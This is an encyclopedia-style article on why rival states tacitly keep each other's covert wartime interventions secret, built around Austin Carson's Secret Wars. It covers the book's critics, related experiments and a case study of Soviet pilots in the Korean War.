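# Tacit collusion between adversaries to keep covert interventions secret

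## What it means for rivals to keep each other's secrets

Tacit collusion between adversaries occurs when rival states keep the same secret because each gains from it, without agreeing to do so. In wartime, this means that a government discovers its enemy's secret act of war and then helps hide it. This is surprising because exposure could spoil the enemy's military advantage and stir up antiwar feeling in the enemy's own country.

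In *Secret Wars* (2018), the fullest study of the practice, the political scientist Austin Carson found that major powers almost always detect one another's covert interventions in foreign wars and sometimes conceal what they have detected, as American leaders did with Soviet pilots in the Korean War. He argues that both governments stayed silent because they wanted to stop the war from growing. He also mentions similar silences outside large wars, about border clashes between China and the Soviet Union before 1969, air clashes over American surveillance flights into Soviet territory, and the covert side of the rivalry between Iran and Israel.

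### Covert intervention, deniability and limited war

A covert intervention is military involvement in a conflict that the intervening state hides or refuses to admit. Carson defines it a little more narrowly: an outside state gives combat-related aid to one side in a local war, with some personnel taking part, and both conceals its role and avoids acknowledging it. Acknowledgement means an official public admission that something happened, which is different from people knowing about it. The intervening state may send weapons without military markings, soldiers in civilian clothes, or officers called "advisers". Spying and plots to overthrow a government can also be covert, but Carson leaves them out because they do not aim to change what happens on a battlefield. Ordinary military secrecy is different too, because an army that hides the hour of its next attack still fights openly under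 its own flag.

Keeping a rival's secret depends heavily on plausible deniability, which lets a government deny its part in an act without anyone being able to show at once that it is lying. The classic device is to call soldiers "volunteers". In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews of Carson's book with a reply, the political scientist Dan Reiter pointed out that the word has covered many different things. China sent massive numbers of regular troops into Korea and called them volunteers, which hid very little. Germany sent a moderate force to the Spanish Civil War and genuinely tried to keep its sponsorship secret. Spain later let volunteers join the German side on the Eastern Front as the Blue Division. The Americans of the Lincoln Battalion, who fought in Spain without their government's sanction, were volunteers in the ordinary sense. Deniability therefore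 comes in degrees, and governments go on using the label after it has stopped fooling anyone. In his reply to Reiter, Carson wrote of "(im)plausible denial".

In a limited war, the parties keep the fighting within bounds of place, weapons or participants, though they could go further. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, a post on the blog Isegoria, reprints a passage in which the economist Thomas Schelling used the Korean War as the example. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu river into China or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack the American bases in Japan or bomb anything in South Korea.

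Escalation is the breaking of such bounds. Carson's definition of large-scale escalation, which the reviewer John Schuessler quotes in the H-Diplo roundtable, covers a war that has spread to a whole region or beyond, and also direct, large-scale combat between major powers that they publicly acknowledge. Under this definition, two air forces could shoot at each other for years without large-scale escalation, so long as the war stayed local and neither government admitted the fighting. This comes close to making secrecy succeed by definition. It is more useful to test whether fighting that nobody admits is less likely to lead to a wider war.

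### What tacit collusion is, and what resembles it

A government that detects a covert intervention can expose it or collude in keeping it secret. In Carson's terms, a government exposes an intervention by publishing its evidence or confirming allegations that others have made. A government that colludes keeps its evidence private, and if journalists allege an intervention, it denies the allegation or says nothing. Carson compares this to siblings who know about each other's hidden Halloween candy or forged homework. Even if they have never discussed it, neither tells their parents, because telling might provoke a reaction that both would regret.

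An explicit secret agreement rests on communication. Two firms whose managers meet and fix a price have made promises, and each can accuse the other of breaking them. Carson also imagines a firm that discovers a competitor evading tax through offshore accounts and keeps quiet, because a scandal would bring regulators down on the whole industry. These firms have promised each other nothing, and the silence lasts only as long as each reads the other's interests correctly. In *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret*, a review of Carson's book, Winter-Levy (2019) notes that Carson uses "collusion" mostly for this kind of unspoken cooperation. Historians find it hard to prove because it leaves no treaty in the archive, only internal papers in which officials may or may not have written down why they kept quiet.

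A state that hides only its own acts is usually trying to fool the enemy. China entered the Korean War in secret to gain an operational advantage, and that kind of secrecy loses its value as soon as the enemy finds out. Tacit collusion differs because it can begin only after the adversary has discovered the secret.

A government may also stay silent about a covert intervention because it does not know about it. Alexandra Perina, a lawyer at the US State Department, writes in an article excerpted in Just Security's *The costs of covertness* that states can use cyber tools to do damage that the victim may not recognise for years, or may never trace to the right culprit. An outsider cannot tell from the victim's silence whether it is colluding or unaware. Proof that the victim detected the act, such as a declassified intelligence report, does not establish why it stayed silent, since it may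 have been protecting its intelligence source. Carson's definition of collusion covers any government that "detects but does not publicize or confirm" an intervention, but showing collusion in the stricter sense, where each rival gains from keeping the same secret, requires evidence of why each of them kept it.

### Who knows, and who has heard it officially

Carson warns in the H-Diplo reply that "covert" does not mean "uniformly and perfectly secret". A president may, for instance, describe a covert operation to a congressional committee behind closed doors, partly to show hawkish legislators that the government is doing more than it appears to. At least five parties can know different amounts about the same operation: the intervening government, the rival government, the allies of either, the press and the public.

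| | The rival is deceived | Tacit collusion | The rival exposes the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening government | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Rival government | Does not know | Knows, and keeps its evidence private | Knows, and publishes or confirms it |
| Allies | May know | May know | Know |
| Press | May suspect | May suspect, or may report it | Reports it with official backing |
| Public | Has no official word | May have heard reports, but has no official word | Hears it officially from the rival |

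Collusion requires that the rival government know about the intervention and that neither side officially acknowledge it to the public. Allies and reporters may know a lot or very little. If the press reports the intervention widely but the governments involved still do not acknowledge it, it is an open secret. Carson's examples include Russia's "little green men", the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine, and the American drone strikes in Pakistan. Israel's nuclear arsenal is not an intervention, but it is also an open secret because it is widely known and Israel does not confirm it.

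### Why acknowledgement matters when the facts are out

Open secrets are hard to explain if secrecy only serves to keep people ignorant. They persist partly for political reasons, because leaders can leave a newspaper report unanswered more easily than an official statement, which invites demands for a response. There are also legal reasons. Customary international law grows out of what states do and their belief that the law permits or requires it, so when a state openly defends its own act, other states may use that act as a precedent.

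Winter-Levy credits Perina with the argument that covert acts which states refuse to admit cannot count as evidence of state practice. Perina's abstract for *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, which Anderson (2015) reproduced on the legal site Lawfare, is more cautious. It leaves open whether covert practice can count, and suggests that a covert violation may damage a legal rule less than an overt one because secrecy denies the act value as a precedent. Marie Aronsson-Storrier's book *Publicity in International Law Making* takes the firmer line that acts must be both publicly known and acknowledged to qualify as state practice. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn’t Always Golden* discusses the American documents authorising espionage that Edward Snowden leaked, and likewise argues that leaked conduct becomes state practice only if the state publicly acknowledges it.

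This gives both rivals a modest reason to prefer silence. An accusation may lead the accused state to stop denying the act and defend it, and other states can then cite that defence. But Perina also sees drawbacks to silence. A government that believes its covert conduct is lawful gives up the chance to say so and leaves others to define the law. Unacknowledged force can also weaken the law more generally by making people doubt that the rules bind anyone. Perina asks readers to imagine a strike in East Africa that kills a person with ties to a terrorist group. Some reports blame the United States, whose officials decline to comment, and others blame local rivals working for a different government. No state claims or justifies the strike, so other governments have no stated legal theory to object to and cannot know whether a state might one day apply the same theory on their own territory.

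The law does not explain everything, because people keep up such pretences even where no law applies. Reiter asked in the H-Diplo roundtable why the "fig leaf of public denial" should matter so much when everyone knows what is going on, and compared the situation to a roomful of people ignoring an elephant. Reiter thought Carson's book had only begun to answer the question.

### Where the idea came from

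The sociologist Erving Goffman had studied a small-scale version of this in everyday encounters. His 1955 essay "On Face-Work", reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (Goffman 1967), defines face as the positive social value that a person claims in an encounter through the part others take him to be playing. People do face-work to keep events consistent with their own face and with other people's. One method is "studied nonobservance", in which a person gives no sign that his own stomach is rumbling, or acts as if he has not seen somebody else stumble. Goffman adds in a footnote that parade-ground etiquette may oblige soldiers to treat a comrade who faints as if he were not there.

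Goffman also describes what happens when somebody does draw attention to the stumble. The others challenge the offender, who offers an apology or excuse, and when they accept it, the offender shows gratitude. If the offender refuses to play along, the challengers can let the matter drop, which shows that they were bluffing, or they can retaliate violently or walk out. A government is in much the same position when it officially accuses its enemy of secretly fighting it and the enemy dismisses the accusation. Goffman's motives for saving another person's face include the wish to avoid that person's hostility, so the comparison can apply even to states at war, which care little about each other's feelings.

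The metaphor of the theatre also comes from Goffman. As Winter-Levy explains it, performers keep backstage whatever does not fit their roles. In Carson's version, the backstage is conduct that rival governments can see and the public cannot, and the performance is a limited war. The rivals share this backstage even though they may be killing each other. Interviewed for E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson called the adversary "a co-star in the performance" and named hawkish citizens at home as the main audience.

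*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, explains how enemies arrive at limits. Schelling observes that limits need agreement or at least mutual recognition, but enemies at war can hardly negotiate and would not trust the result if they did. They rely instead on tacit bargaining, in which communication is incomplete or impossible. Schelling's first example is a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. Each tries to think of a place so obvious that the other will expect to be expected there. Schelling put similar puzzles to small, admittedly unscientific samples. In one, two parachutists with identical maps had to find each other without communicating, and seven of eight respondents chose the bridge on the map.

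Tacit coordination can work even when interests conflict. A parachutist who lands far from the obvious meeting place will resent the longer walk but make it anyway, because otherwise the parachutists won't meet. Similarly, enemies may settle on a conspicuous limit, such as a river or a class of weapon, even though it suits one of them better than the other. Carson asks what happens after one side crosses that limit. If the crossing stays out of public view, both governments can continue to act as if the limit still held.

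Schelling and Goffman knew each other's work. Jaworski (2019) reports in *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice* that they met in Washington in the late 1950s, at Goffman's initiative, and that Goffman gave Schelling a reprint of "On Face-Work". Schelling later called it a "brilliant study in the relation of game theory to gamesmanship" in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that cites Goffman more often than any other author.

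Carson first read both writers in graduate school, after a period at Washington think tanks and with a lasting interest in the theatrical side of Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations before the 2003 Iraq War. The doctoral research began with the puzzle of collusion between enemies. It led to an article on the Korean War, *Facing Off and Saving Face*, which *International Organization* published online in October 2015 and in print in 2016. The article applied the term "tacit collusion" to adversaries who know of each other's covert activity and choose not to publicise it. The book followed in 2018, with chapters on the Spanish Civil War (1936–1939), the Korean War (1950–1953), the Vietnam War (1964–1968) and the war in Afghanistan (1979–1986). An earlier chapter traces the rise of covert warfare after the First World War, and the conclusion discusses Iran's part in the fighting in American-occupied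 Iraq.

In the interview, Carson limited the theory to sustained covert campaigns by outside powers in wars that could plausibly set off a larger conflict. Carson excluded isolated commando raids, drone strikes in Yemen and covert action in peacetime, where other motives often dominate. Even in the wars the theory covers, Carson does not claim to have found a "master cause" of all secrecy and expects other reasons for it to operate in the same conflict, according to a passage quoted in the Naval War College Review's *Secret Wars*.

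## Why a state might hide its enemy's intervention

A government that catches its enemy fighting in secret could embarrass the enemy by saying so. It might also win over neutral countries and push its own allies to do more. Carson's explanation of why leaders pass up these gains depends on six premises, though he does not list them in this form.

1. A large war would cost both rivals more than either could hope to gain from the local one.
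2. When an enemy attacks openly, hawks at home demand retaliation, and leaders find it hard to refuse them.
3. Each rival also takes the other's open acts as a sign of wider aims, because a state that openly breaks the limits of a war seems not to care about them.
4. Rivals usually detect each other's covert acts, while the public usually does not.
5. A state that keeps quiet about what it has detected spares both governments the pressure from hawks, and shows the enemy that it wants to keep the war limited.
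6. The other parties who know, such as allies, will keep quiet too.

If this argument holds, a government that exposes its enemy's intervention gains some good publicity but raises the risk of a war it does not want. Carson said in the E-International Relations interview that exposure "surrenders control of a conflict by inviting domestic constraints".

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real war. Let L be what a large war would cost the state that has detected the intervention, and let Δp be the amount by which exposure would raise the chance of such a war. Let g be what the state would gain by exposing its enemy, and q the chance that others will reveal the secret anyway. Silence prevents the added risk only if the others keep quiet, so the state stays silent if

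(1 − q) × Δp × L > g

Suppose a large war would do a state 100 units of harm, exposing its enemy's intervention would make that war four percentage points likelier, and the state would gain 2 units from the exposure. Let q be the probability that someone else will reveal the intervention anyway. If q is 0, silence spares the state an expected 0.04 × 100 = 4 units of harm, which is more than the 2 it would gain, so it stays silent. If q is 0.6, silence spares it only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units, so it exposes its enemy. The state does better by staying silent when q is below 0.5 and by exposing its enemy when q is above 0.5.

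Here g covers only what the state gains by speaking up itself, such as a reputation for candour. If the state would gain just as much from a newspaper breaking the story, then q makes no difference and the state should compare 4 with 2. The formula also describes only one of the rivals. Tacit collusion requires the intervening state to prefer secrecy too, because it could end the arrangement at any time by boasting about the intervention.

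### Why a war that nobody wants might be hard to avoid

Few people would dispute that a large war would hurt both sides. Schuessler argued in the H-Diplo roundtable that this makes the rest of the argument harder to believe. If a large war would be such a disaster, it is unclear why hawks carry so much political weight, or why two governments that both dread it have such trouble telling each other so.

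Carson replied that the danger is unintended escalation, in which one side retaliates, the other answers, and leaders lose control. He also assumes that the people who call for retaliation may care less than their leaders about avoiding a large war. In the worked example, an airstrike makes a large war four percentage points more likely, and someone could favour the airstrike while still dreading that war. This seems a good answer to Schuessler, at least where the risk of each step looks small.

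Schuessler also argued that the stakes must be moderate. In the wars that Carson studied, the major powers cared enough to intervene but could accept defeat. When the stakes are high enough, defeat may be as bad as a large war, so a state has less reason to hold back. Suppose that exposing the enemy would also rally enough support to cut the chance of losing the local war by three percentage points. If the harm from defeat is 20, this adds 0.6 to the gain from exposure, for a total of 2.6, which is still less than the harm of 4 from going public. If the harm from defeat is 100, it adds 3, for a total of 5, and the state goes public.

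Schuessler concluded that the theory would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. This limit narrows the theory considerably, and Carson's reply did not address it. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review* for Small Wars Journal, observed that Carson's criteria for when the theory applies make it hard to rebut. The theory covers local wars that have not escalated to a large scale, and these tend to be wars in which nobody valued victory very highly.

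### Pressure from hawks

In *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, Cho (2018) gives a psychological reason to expect public pressure after an open attack. Cho argues that a provocation angers people and engages their sense of honour, which makes them more willing to escalate. Leaders have also worried about provoking each other in this way. Cho cites the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, who argued during the Cuban Missile Crisis that a naval blockade was better than an airstrike partly because a sudden attack might provoke the Soviet Union into a response that led to general war.

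Experiments on cyberattacks offer some evidence about whether secrecy reduces the pressure to retaliate. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) found that people supported retaliation less when the government was less certain who was responsible. They had 2,025 Americans choose which of two hypothetical attacks to retaliate against, given the proposed means of retaliation and the chance of escalation. In a typical question, intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China carried out one attack and 40% certain that Britain carried out the other (Georgia Tech, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, 2024). Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, likewise argue from a survey experiment that the certainty and timing of attribution affect public support for retaliation more than how much damage the attack did or whether it was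 a cyberattack.

Jardine and colleagues also found that people gave the benefit of the doubt more readily to allies than to rivals. This complicates Carson's argument, which is about rivals, because doubt about who is responsible may calm people least when the suspect is a rival.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, ran an experiment with 735 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either a cyberattack or an armed one. After reading about a cyberattack, 40.7% of the cadets chose to escalate in response, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack.

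This seems to count against the idea that deniable attacks make escalation less likely, but part of the gap comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber means to armed force, or from a proxy to the state behind it. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army therefore had no response available that counted as escalation. To account for this, Sukin and Hedgecock compared the answers with what random choice would produce. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54% chose to escalate, against 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% did, against 29% expected by chance. The definition therefore does not explain the whole effect.

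When the Iranian army had attacked, 27% of the cadets wanted an armed strike on Iran, the most dangerous option. Only 7% did when the Iranian-sponsored group had attacked, even though 71% of the cadets who read about that group thought its ties to Iran were strong. Carson's theory concerns large-scale escalation, so this result fits it fairly well. A deniable attack seems to make some response more likely but a direct clash between the two states less likely.

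### Leaders who look weak

In the H-Diplo roundtable, Weeks doubted that hawkish voters give a leader a reason for secrecy. If the public wants firmness, a leader who seems to be ignoring a threat will look weak or incompetent, and rivals at home will say so. If the secret comes out, voters may also feel that the leader got around the checks on executive power, even if they would have supported the policy. Weeks thought this mattered less in autocracies, where the supporters a ruler most needs will know what is really going on.

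The formula can include the second of these risks. Let c be the political damage that leaders suffer if others reveal both the enemy's intervention and the leaders' silence about it. Leaders now stay silent only if (1 − q) × Δp × L is greater than g + q × c. With q at 0.2, silence avoids an expected loss of 3.2, which is enough if leaders give up only the gain of 2 by staying silent. If c is 10, the right side rises to 4, and they expose the enemy. A fairly small chance of a leak can therefore end the silence in a country where voters punish cover-ups.

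Carson conceded that his theory leaves out much of what motivates leaders, but he thought that leaders who want to stay in office will very often also want to avoid a regional or global war. He also accepted that covert action can give a false impression of inaction, and said this might explain why some governments pair a covert operation with a more restrained open one. Press reports can also reassure hawks that the government is doing something. These remedies work best for leaders hiding their own operations. Leaders hiding an enemy's operation are probably best protected if their country is already fighting openly in the same war, because it is then hard to accuse the government of doing nothing.

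Abram Shulsky, who reviewed Carson's book for the Naval War College Review, pointed out that exposure can also make a leader look weak if the government complains loudly about an enemy's intervention and then does little about it. A leader who has decided not to retaliate may therefore prefer to keep the intervention secret. Hawks influence this decision, as Carson says, but the leader may be acting more to protect a personal reputation than to prevent a war.

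### Whether rivals understand secret signals

The theory also requires rivals to interpret each other's actions correctly. Shulsky explains why a covert intervention might be a believable sign of restraint. The intervening state has to send a smaller force with fewer kinds of weapons, supply it less efficiently, and give up the credit for standing by its friends. A state that wanted to win by any means would not accept these handicaps. The state that detects the intervention also shows restraint by saying nothing, because it gives up a propaganda victory. Carson gives a more recent example in his roundtable reply. He wrote that in clashes between Iran and the United States in 2019 and 2020, observers could take covert reactions as a wish to calm things down and open ones as an invitation to a wider conflict.

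In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) studied Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. They found that adversaries and local allies noticed the covert aid and drew conclusions about how determined the sender was. They argue that such a signal can be credible because the sender spends resources it cannot get back, risks escalation by the enemy, and risks trouble at home. They also argue that an audience judges covert aid by what else the sender could have done, so if everyone knows that a president cannot send troops openly, covert aid looks like a strong commitment compared with doing nothing.

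O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the article persuasive overall but noted that each of these reasons can point the other way. Covert action costs less than open action, states often choose it because it carries less risk of escalation, and a leader who hides an operation may be planning to drop it if voters find out. A covert operation could therefore easily look like a sign of weak commitment. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones. In some of the covert cases, American leaders ruled out open intervention because they feared a world war. In most, including Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1964–73, they thought the stakes too low to justify an invasion. An enemy who saw only the covert operation would have had trouble telling which motive lay behind it.

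O'Rourke also found the case studies circular in places, since the main message a covert intervention sends seems to be that the state is willing to intervene covertly. In *Secret Wars*, covert intervention signals restraint, whereas in *Covert Communication* it signals resolve. It can convey both, because it is more than doing nothing and less than open war, but the enemy has to infer a lot.

Silence is even harder to interpret. It can reassure the intervening state only if that state knows its rival has detected the intervention. Even then, the rival may be keeping quiet for another reason, such as to protect an intelligence source. Carson's claim about hawks is therefore more convincing than his claim about signals, because a public that has not heard about an attack will not demand retaliation for it, however the enemy interprets the silence.

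### Why an obvious lie might help

Reiter's question about the "fig leaf" of denial is a serious problem for the formula as it stands, because the formula treats a leak as being as dangerous as official exposure. Suppose instead that a leak neither government confirms brings only a share s of the added risk. The state then stays silent if (1 − q × s) × Δp × L > g. With q at 0.6 and s at 0.5, silence saves 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the state keeps quiet when it would have gone public under the original formula. The problem remains if s is close to 1.

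Carson argues in the book, as Schuessler summarises it, that a government that refuses to admit the obvious shows how committed it is to keeping the war limited. In the roundtable, Carson agreed that researchers should study the psychology of open secrets, and suggested experiments on how elites and the public react to them.

*Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) reports three survey experiments on the American public. Participants read a fictional news report in which a foreign navy attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them. Independent observers said the attacking ships looked Iranian. Some participants then read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the others read that the minister had denied it. Everyone rated four responses: public condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes, and a declaration of war followed by an invasion. Bloch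 and McManus combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Evidence against the attacker | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, September 2022 | 954 | Independent observers | Nearly 14 points lower |
| Qatar, September 2022 | 477 | Independent observers | About half as large again as for Iran |
| Iran, July 2023 | 492 | Witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | Lower, by less than a quarter of the first result; not significant at the 95% level |

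In the first experiment, the denial cut support for an airstrike by 22% and support for war by 19%. Bloch and McManus estimated that 32% of the effect came from doubt about whether Iran was responsible, 22% from less worry about America's reputation and 10% from people feeling less insulted. In the Qatar experiment, doubt accounted for 60%, presumably because people found a denial from a friendlier country easier to believe.

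A denial that experts see through still fools some people, which is part of the answer to Reiter. That does not explain why officials who have read the intelligence would care about the denial, but the point about reputation might. Bloch and McManus compare the victim's government to a professor who bans outside reading in class. The professor can ignore a student who is looking at a phone, because the professor could plausibly have missed it. If the student holds up a newspaper, the professor has to react or lose authority. An attacker's denial gives the victim's government a similar excuse not to respond.

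The July 2023 result suggests that the excuse is less effective when the evidence is strong. It is hard to say exactly why, because Bloch and McManus added several kinds of evidence at once, including satellite imagery released by the American government. If the amount of evidence weakened the denial, the victim's silence would not have saved it, but if confirmation by the victim's own government weakened it, silence matters a good deal. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, which Bloch and McManus discuss, found no significant difference in American support for an airstrike or war between cases where Russia admitted causing an explosion at a NATO base and cases where it denied doing so. None of these experiments compared participants who read about a government that published its evidence with participants who read about one that kept quiet, which would be the most direct test of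 the theory.

### Who detects an intervention, and who else knows

Carson's claim that major powers almost always detect each other's interventions is based on the interventions that historians know about. Reiter warns that governments that want secrecy often hide or destroy records, and that the evidence may be thinnest for small interventions, recent ones and those by authoritarian states. An intervention that stayed hidden from both the enemy and historians would not be among Carson's cases, so the true rate of detection is probably somewhat lower than the cases suggest. Small forces are easier to hide, and Reiter mentions that Norway secretly sent a token force to the Vietnam War.

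The premise that other parties will stay quiet is less secure. Carson argues that a state is more likely to collude if others who know the secret are not exposing it. Weeks replied that this leaves unexplained why the others are silent, and Carson's response did not address the objection.

Suppose that each of the other parties who know has an independent 10% chance of revealing the secret. With six such parties, the chance that at least one reveals it is 47%, just below the 50% at which the state in the worked example goes public. A seventh party raises the chance to 52%, so the state goes public. New observers, such as satellite companies and amateur investigators, could therefore change the state's decision. If the other parties are governments making the same calculation, their expectations can also be self-fulfilling, because each will keep quiet if it expects the rest to, but may hurry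 to speak first if it expects a leak. Carson's premises alone don't determine which of these will happen.

### Whether secrecy encourages intervention

Weeks raised the further problem that leaders partly choose the risks they later use secrecy to control. A leader who plans a dangerous intervention has more reason to hide it, but the type of government might explain both the plan and the secrecy. Autocrats may take more military risks because they have less to fear from voters, and they may find it easier to keep secrets. If so, escalation risk and secrecy would occur together even if one did not cause the other.

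Carson replied that no leader controls the risk alone, since the enemy and outside powers also affect whether a war grows. He added that very different governments have used these methods. Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all intervened covertly, and both Nazi Germany and American leaders during the Vietnam War kept quiet about interventions they had detected. This is a reasonable answer on the type of government, but leaders of every type might still choose bolder interventions because they expect the enemy to keep quiet.

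In the E-International Relations interview, Carson accepted that collusion probably creates "something of a moral hazard", meaning that protection from the consequences of a risk encourages people to take it. A state that trusts its rival not to expose it has less to fear from intervening and is more likely to do it. Carson noted that the rival can still harm the intervening state in other ways, and covert retaliation may be one of them.

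Suppose an open intervention carries a 5% risk of a large war, and a secret one that the rival helps to hide carries a 1% risk. Six secret interventions together carry a risk of almost 6%, so if states intervene secretly six times where they would have intervened openly once, secrecy makes a large war slightly more likely. Nobody knows how many secret interventions actually replace each open one. O'Rourke counted eleven covert American regime-change attempts for every overt one, but her ratio is not a measure of this, because most of the attempts were not interventions in a war between others. Still, American leaders thought most of the covert targets were not worth an invasion, so at least some of those operations would probably not have happened if the leaders had been unable to act secretly.

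## Silence without an agreement: Soviet pilots in the Korean War

Soviet and American pilots fought each other over North Korea for most of the Korean War, and neither government told its public. If exposing an enemy's intervention can set off demands for retaliation, exposing this one probably would have, because Soviet airmen were killing Americans.

The war began in June 1950, when communist North Korea invaded the South. By October an American-led United Nations (UN) force had driven the invaders back and was advancing towards the Yalu river, the border with China. Stalin had promised air cover for any army that China sent. *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991), by the military writer Steven Zaloga, reports that Stalin went back on this promise by 10 October because he feared American bombers and did not want to give the United States a pretext for a nuclear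 attack. He relented within weeks. Weathersby's *New Russian Documents on the Korean War* explains that Chinese troops could hardly have entered Korea under the American bombing without air cover, which China could not provide itself. Soviet fighters first met American planes on 1 November, over the Yalu bridge that the Chinese were crossing. Two weeks later Mao thanked Stalin for pilots who, by Mao's count, had shot down 23 American planes in 12 days.

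The Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jets from Chinese airfields in Manchuria, and their units became the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993), an American army thesis, draws on articles by Georgy Lobov, who commanded the corps. Lobov wrote that by 1952 the corps had three fighter divisions and two anti-aircraft divisions, with separate regiments for night fighting and searchlights. Its main job was to stop American B-29 bombers from cutting the communist supply lines. On 23 October 1951, about 150 MiGs attacked eight B-29s and their escort over the airfield at Namsi. Five days later, the Americans flew their last daylight bomber raid of the war, according to the website Korean War Educator.

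### Hiding the pilots

The Soviet air force tried to pass its pilots off as Koreans, according to Zaloga. The MiGs carried North Korean markings and the pilots wore North Korean uniforms, though Weathersby, interviewed by American RadioWorks, said the uniforms were Chinese. Pilots were supposed to speak Korean on the radio. Few understood it, so each carried a small tablet with common Korean messages spelled out in Cyrillic letters. Reading from it was hopeless in a dogfight, and commanders gradually relaxed the rules. By early 1953, Lineer notes, the MiGs that American pilots met bore the plain Soviet red star.

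The limits on where pilots could fly mattered more. Soviet commanders kept them north of a line from Pyongyang to Wonsan and forbade them to fly over the Yellow Sea. In an order quoted by Korean War Educator, Stalin explained that he wanted to be sure the enemy would not capture a pilot. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected over UN-held ground after attacking B-29s and shot himself rather than be taken prisoner. According to a 2003 Washington Times review of a book by the historian Xiaoming Zhang, captured pilots were supposed to claim to be Eurasian Chinese of Soviet extraction. Zhang found that nobody ever had to use this cover story, although the reviewer had heard that one or two pilots defected.

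In September 1951 the Soviet news agency Tass denied that Soviet troops were in North Korea. The denial was false, because Soviet anti-aircraft crews served there, and it did not mention the airfields in Manchuria.

Secrecy made the Soviet pilots less effective. The Americans took advantage of the line their opponents could not cross. The Soviet command also replaced whole divisions at once, and Lobov complained that the newcomers knew little about combat in Korea because everything about the Soviet role in the war was secret. In July 1953 a report by the corps to the Soviet Air Forces (1953) examined why its fighters had become less effective.

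Most of the disguise can't have fooled the Americans once they heard Russian on the radio. But the flight limits kept wrecks, bodies and prisoners out of UN hands. So although the American government knew who was flying the MiGs, it would have had little evidence to show a sceptical public if Moscow had denied everything.

### How many fought

Carson estimates that the Soviet Union sent 40,000 to 70,000 people for air combat and anti-aircraft defence, as Schuessler reports in the H-Diplo roundtable. Korean War Educator gives a total of 72,000, including 5,000 pilots. Lobov's much lower figure of 26,000 is the strength of the corps at one time, and at least twelve air divisions served in turn. The American government had a fair idea of the scale. Winter-Levy quotes a CIA report that as many as 30,000 Russians were "physically involved" in the war.

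The losses are harder to establish.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft shot down by Soviet crews, in Soviet records | 1,097 | H-Diplo |
| The same, in other Soviet accounts | At least 1,200 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Air-to-air losses acknowledged by the US Air Force | 139 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| MiG-15s of all nationalities claimed by American Sabre pilots | 792 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
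| Soviet aircraft lost | 110 or 345 | Korean War Educator |
| Soviet deaths | 319 pilots, 200 pilots, or 299 people of all roles | Korean War Educator |

Zaloga calls the Soviet claims grossly exaggerated and blames a habit of accepting them without verification. But the comparison with 139 is not quite fair, because that figure excludes planes shot down by anti-aircraft guns, and many of the Soviet crews were gunners. The two sides' figures for Namsi are also closer than their totals. Lobov claimed 12 B-29s and four F-84 fighters for the loss of one MiG. Korean War Educator gives the American figures as three B-29s shot down, four that crash-landed, three more that had to be scrapped, one F-84, and four MiGs. For the bombers, at least, the Soviet claim was not far off the ten that were lost or badly damaged. Fifty-five B-29 crewmen died or went missing that week.

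### What Washington knew, and when

On 12 October 1950 the CIA told Truman that it had no indication that the Soviet Union intended to intervene directly. Soviet pilots were in combat less than three weeks later. The proof came from Soviet air force radio traffic, which a small group of American linguists listened to in Seoul, as one of them recalled in American Heritage. RallyPoint's *Korean War* quotes another listener, who remembered hearing Soviet ground controllers direct Soviet pilots against American ones.

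On 30 March 1951 the CIA (1951) reported in a daily digest that the Air Force had intercepted urgent conversations in excellent Russian between fighters and ground stations. It called this "the first acceptable evidence" that Soviet pilots were flying some of the enemy planes. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Americans realised very quickly that they were facing Soviet pilots, and individual American pilots may well have done. But for the first five months, the government could have stayed silent because it was unsure. Tacit collusion in the strict sense probably began no earlier than the spring of 1951.

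Later papers gradually became more definite, except for an estimate published in December 1951. CIA's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea Through Mid-1952* (1951) called it only "probable" that Soviet airmen were flying Chinese aircraft and said the full extent of their involvement was unknown. Several agencies had to approve each estimate, which may explain the caution. By July 1952, a CIA digest (1952) reported that Soviet pilots still flew most of the MiG-15s the Americans encountered.

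The best-known phrase, that "a de facto air war exists" between the UN and the Soviet Union, comes from a National Intelligence Estimate that the intelligence agencies approved on 28 July 1952. The estimate appeared two days later, and the U.S. State Department has since published it as *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*. Winter-Levy dates the phrase to memos of late 1951 and early 1952, but this is probably too early, given how cautious the December estimate was.

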